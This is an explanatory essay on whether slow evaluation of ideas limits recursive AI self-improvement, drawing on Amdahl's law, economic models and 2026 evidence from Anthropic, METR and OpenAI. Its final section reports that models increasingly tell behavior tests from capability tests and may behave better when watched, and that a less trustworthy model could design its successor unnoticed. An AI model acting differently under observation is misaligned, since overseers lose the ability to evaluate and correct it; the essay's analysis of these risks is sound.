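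Accuracy matters as well as speed. Suppose a good choice makes the next machine 10% better and a bad one makes it 10% worse. If each machine chooses well 90% of the time, the twentieth successor will typically be about 4.5 times as good as the original. At 60% it will be only 1.35 times as good, and at 50% it will be slightly worse. A machine could avoid these losses by testing each successor and going back to the old version after a failure, but the tests take time.

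Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, asks whether the gains from one round of self-improvement can sustain further rounds, and describes three possible answers. In the first, good designs are so rare that returns are logarithmic, as in Jones's model with an exponential distribution. A thousand units of work then produce 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting those raises the figure only to 6.915, so the process stalls.

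Yudkowsky attributes the second answer to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. On this view, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of all progress, so the world economy grows faster but no one system gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky defends the third answer, an intelligence explosion. He argues that human evolution didn't need exponentially more selection to produce each large gain in intelligence, and that an AI could also use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, which humans never could.

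The evolutionary evidence is weaker on judging designs than on generating them, because evolution tested every design in the real world over millions of years. Its record suggests that better brains weren't hopelessly rare, but not that anyone could have identified them without a trial. Hanson's position is stronger if most testing happens in other people's laboratories and businesses, because one AI can't speed it all up by thinking harder. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle. In the explosion scenario, the AI orders custom proteins from laboratories that can deliver within 72 hours. That is still a slow outside step, so the scenario works only if the AI needs very few rounds of it.

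### When one step stays slow

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days. Researchers spend eight days thinking of an idea, writing the code and preparing the experiment, and two days judging whether the idea works. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, that part takes less than two hours, but the judging still takes two days. The cycle now takes 2.08 days, so research is 4.8 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, research would be only 5 times as fast.

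In general, if judging takes 20% of the cycle and becomes j times faster while everything else becomes g times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (0.2/j + 0.8/g)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The next table applies it to several cases, including some where the number of cycles needed per success also changes.

| Rest of the cycle | Judging | Cycles per success | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
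| 10 times faster | Same speed | Same | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | Same speed | Same | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times faster | Same speed | Same | 4.98 |
| 100 times faster | Twice as fast | Same | 9.3 |
| 100 times faster | 10 times faster | Same | 36 |
| 100 times faster | Same speed | Half as many | 9.6 |
| 100 times faster | Half as fast | Same | 2.5 |

Making everything except judging 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster adds almost nothing to the overall speedup, while doubling the speed of judging nearly doubles it. Better ideas help about as much, because a generator that needs half as many trials for each success halves the judging. The limit of 5 therefore assumes that judging stays as slow as it was and that ideas don't get better. But judging could slow down if better models make subtler mistakes, as in the last row.

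Running tests in parallel also raises the limit, if the laboratory has the equipment and the tests don't depend on each other's results. Even a limit of 5 would allow very rapid progress, since a company could do five years of research in one.

This is already happening at software companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human code review became a new bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Automated tests can't fully replace human reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

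### Can thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law assumes that every idea needs a fixed amount of testing. In practice, a researcher who thinks harder can sometimes skip an experiment or get more out of it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, written e here. Let L be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimenting, both equal to 1 today. A standard formula for research output is

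output = (0.8Lʳ + 0.2Eʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where r = 1 − 1/e

When e = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula is the same as the research-cycle calculation. When e = 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes L^0.8 × E^0.2. The table shows the effect of increasing thinking while experiments stay fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with a million times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
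| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 63,000 |
| 2 | 67 | 640,000 |

Output has a ceiling no matter how much thinking the system does, unless the elasticity is 1 or higher. The debate about whether experiments limit self-improvement is therefore largely about the elasticity's value.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers' labor and the computing power ("compute") available for research can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In one, labor and compute replaced each other easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing amount of compute needed to test ideas on leading models as those models get larger, they hardly replaced each other at all.

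The second version seems closer to the problem of judging, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But four companies over eleven years provide very little data. The amount of thinking per experiment never grew a millionfold at any of them, so even a precise estimate might not apply to a company with millions of AI researchers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks more broadly when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. In its basic model, better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements faster. Progress accelerates if a 1% gain in algorithms raises the rate of new gains by more than 1% through both effects combined.

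Suppose the first effect contributes 0.3%, a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 2%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3, so progress accelerates. If judging is slow because discoveries have to wait for experiments, each 1% of capability might speed them up by only 1%. The total is then 0.8, so progress continues, but the growth rate gradually falls and there is no explosion.

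Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate with real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since companies began using coding agents, and found signs that it was rising. Besides slow experiments, the possible bottlenecks they list include shortages of data or training compute, and a lack of research "taste" in the models, which would leave people to do part of the work.

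Whitfill and Cunningham write in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is useful mainly because it turns a vague disagreement into a quantity that AI companies could measure.

An early speedup can also be misleading. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a laboratory could see quick gains and then a slowdown once the easy improvements run out, even if it can judge new ideas as fast as before.

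### Judging can improve too

Anyone who expects judging to stay slow has to explain why AI would speed up everything else but not judging. Anthropic, for example, now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website. That saves human effort, though the reviewer would have missed the rest. It might also do worse on code written by Claude, if the writer and reviewer make the same mistakes.

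Anthropic also tested whether models can judge what to try next. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

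Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that models have better judgment than researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months is more informative than either win rate. It suggests that models' judgment improves along with their other abilities, although the gain of 13 percentage points amounts to only about 17 of the 129 moments.

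Judging is also easier in AI research than in many other fields, because researchers can measure progress on some of its goals accurately and with little effort. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast less than a year later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was, but Mythos Preview's lead over a skilled person is large.

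Judging ideas can take a lot of work even when the score is clear, as METR found with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, and the two contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

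Smaller improvements take more runs to distinguish from noise. Suppose the results of identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 1%. Detecting a 1% improvement with reasonable confidence takes about eight runs each of the old and new versions. Detecting a 0.1% improvement takes about 800 of each. On the speedrun's standard hardware, those 1,600 runs would take a little over two days. For a model that takes weeks to train, even sixteen runs would usually be impractical, so researchers have to rely on smaller models and hope that the results carry over.

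A method that scores well on a small problem may not work as well on a larger one. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Two human researchers had reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. The agents had an excellent evaluator for this small version of the problem, but the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where they had no quick way to evaluate methods.

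Models could also learn from past trials which small results carry over. A model that judges only its own answers may stop improving after a few rounds, but an AI company has records of real experiments, including unpublished failures. Anthropic argues that models may learn research taste just as they learned to explain jokes, which they were once bad at. This seems plausible for the routine decisions that make up most research. It is less convincing for a radically new design, because the company has no records of anything like it. Anthropic itself thinks people are still better, at least for now, at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. The failed tests of AI research in 2026 support this, since several agents gave up on promising ideas too early.

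### How fast AI research was moving in late 2026

The clearest test of a score that is easy to compute comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's *loss* is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of several OpenAI models on the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training.

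GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. OpenAI thinks new abilities emerge mainly through improvements in this loss, even though the differences look small.

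Loss fell much faster for OpenAI's models in 2026 than before, and a feedback loop could make it fall faster still. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI describing this loop. Researchers can measure a number that is lower for better models, clever ideas can lower it, and better models are better at finding clever ideas. This argument specifies an evaluator, unlike Good's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

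However, the recent acceleration is only weak evidence that the loop is already running. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The fall in loss in 2026 also looks steeper because it followed a slow period. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from training models to reason. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it.

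Only the last step of this judging is quick. A computer can calculate a model's loss without anyone having to give an opinion, but someone has to train the model first. In mathematics, Lean can check a finished proof in minutes, so an avalanche of proofs there needed no comparable experiments. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experimentation, but argues that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, better models could find them with few trials.

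METR gathered more direct evidence about AI's contribution by spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

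In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. But if 12 were right for the work that AI helps with, Amdahl's law would imply that an overall speedup of about 1.9 left about 48% of all the work at its old speed, since 1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52/12) is about 1.9. This work might consist of judging, waiting for training runs, or something else. Employees may also overestimate how much the models help them.

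Anyone who thinks judging already prevents acceleration has to explain this doubling. But it doesn't prove that acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, and the economists' condition requires compute to stay constant. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but said it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

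The measurement may also exaggerate progress. METR warned that the speedup might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Companies can train models on such tasks far more easily than on messy ones.

Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures of AI progress but none in a fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This fits the idea that models improve fastest where they can try things and see the result, though Epoch suggests a simpler reason, that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. Between June and October 2026, the length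 of real tasks that models could reliably complete inside OpenAI kept growing, but much more slowly than forecasts based on such benchmarks implied.

Compute can be scarce even when ideas are plentiful. Anthropic argues that research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how quickly it gets the results. Anthropic expects that if AI systems eventually did all the research, its pace would depend on how much compute they had or how quickly they found more efficient algorithms. AI researchers would also need some of the same compute as their experiments. A company that uses half its chips to run AI researchers has only the other half to test their ideas. Experiments matter a great deal, but they don't set a fixed limit on progress, because better ideas can get more out of the same chips.

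### Better at what?

Once models can do tasks that take people days, comparing two models on such tasks becomes expensive. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. This requires timing people on each task, and timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. By spring 2026, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

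METR titled one of its assessments *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Both can be true, because progress doesn't depend on outsiders being able to measure it.

A company can keep improving its models in this situation by following a score that still works, such as loss. But loss doesn't show whether a model is honest or will follow instructions when nobody is checking. METR found that recent models are increasingly able to tell apart tests of their behavior and tests of their ability, often by noticing that the setting looks fake. A model that recognizes a test of its behavior may behave better than it otherwise would.

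So judging may limit how well people can control self-improvement without slowing it down. A model that predicts text better has a lower loss, which counts as an improvement even if the model is less trustworthy, and its developers could use it to design the next model before anyone noticed the problem. Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research too, but not fast enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining. He therefore proposes that AI companies agree on a level of loss they won't go below until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.
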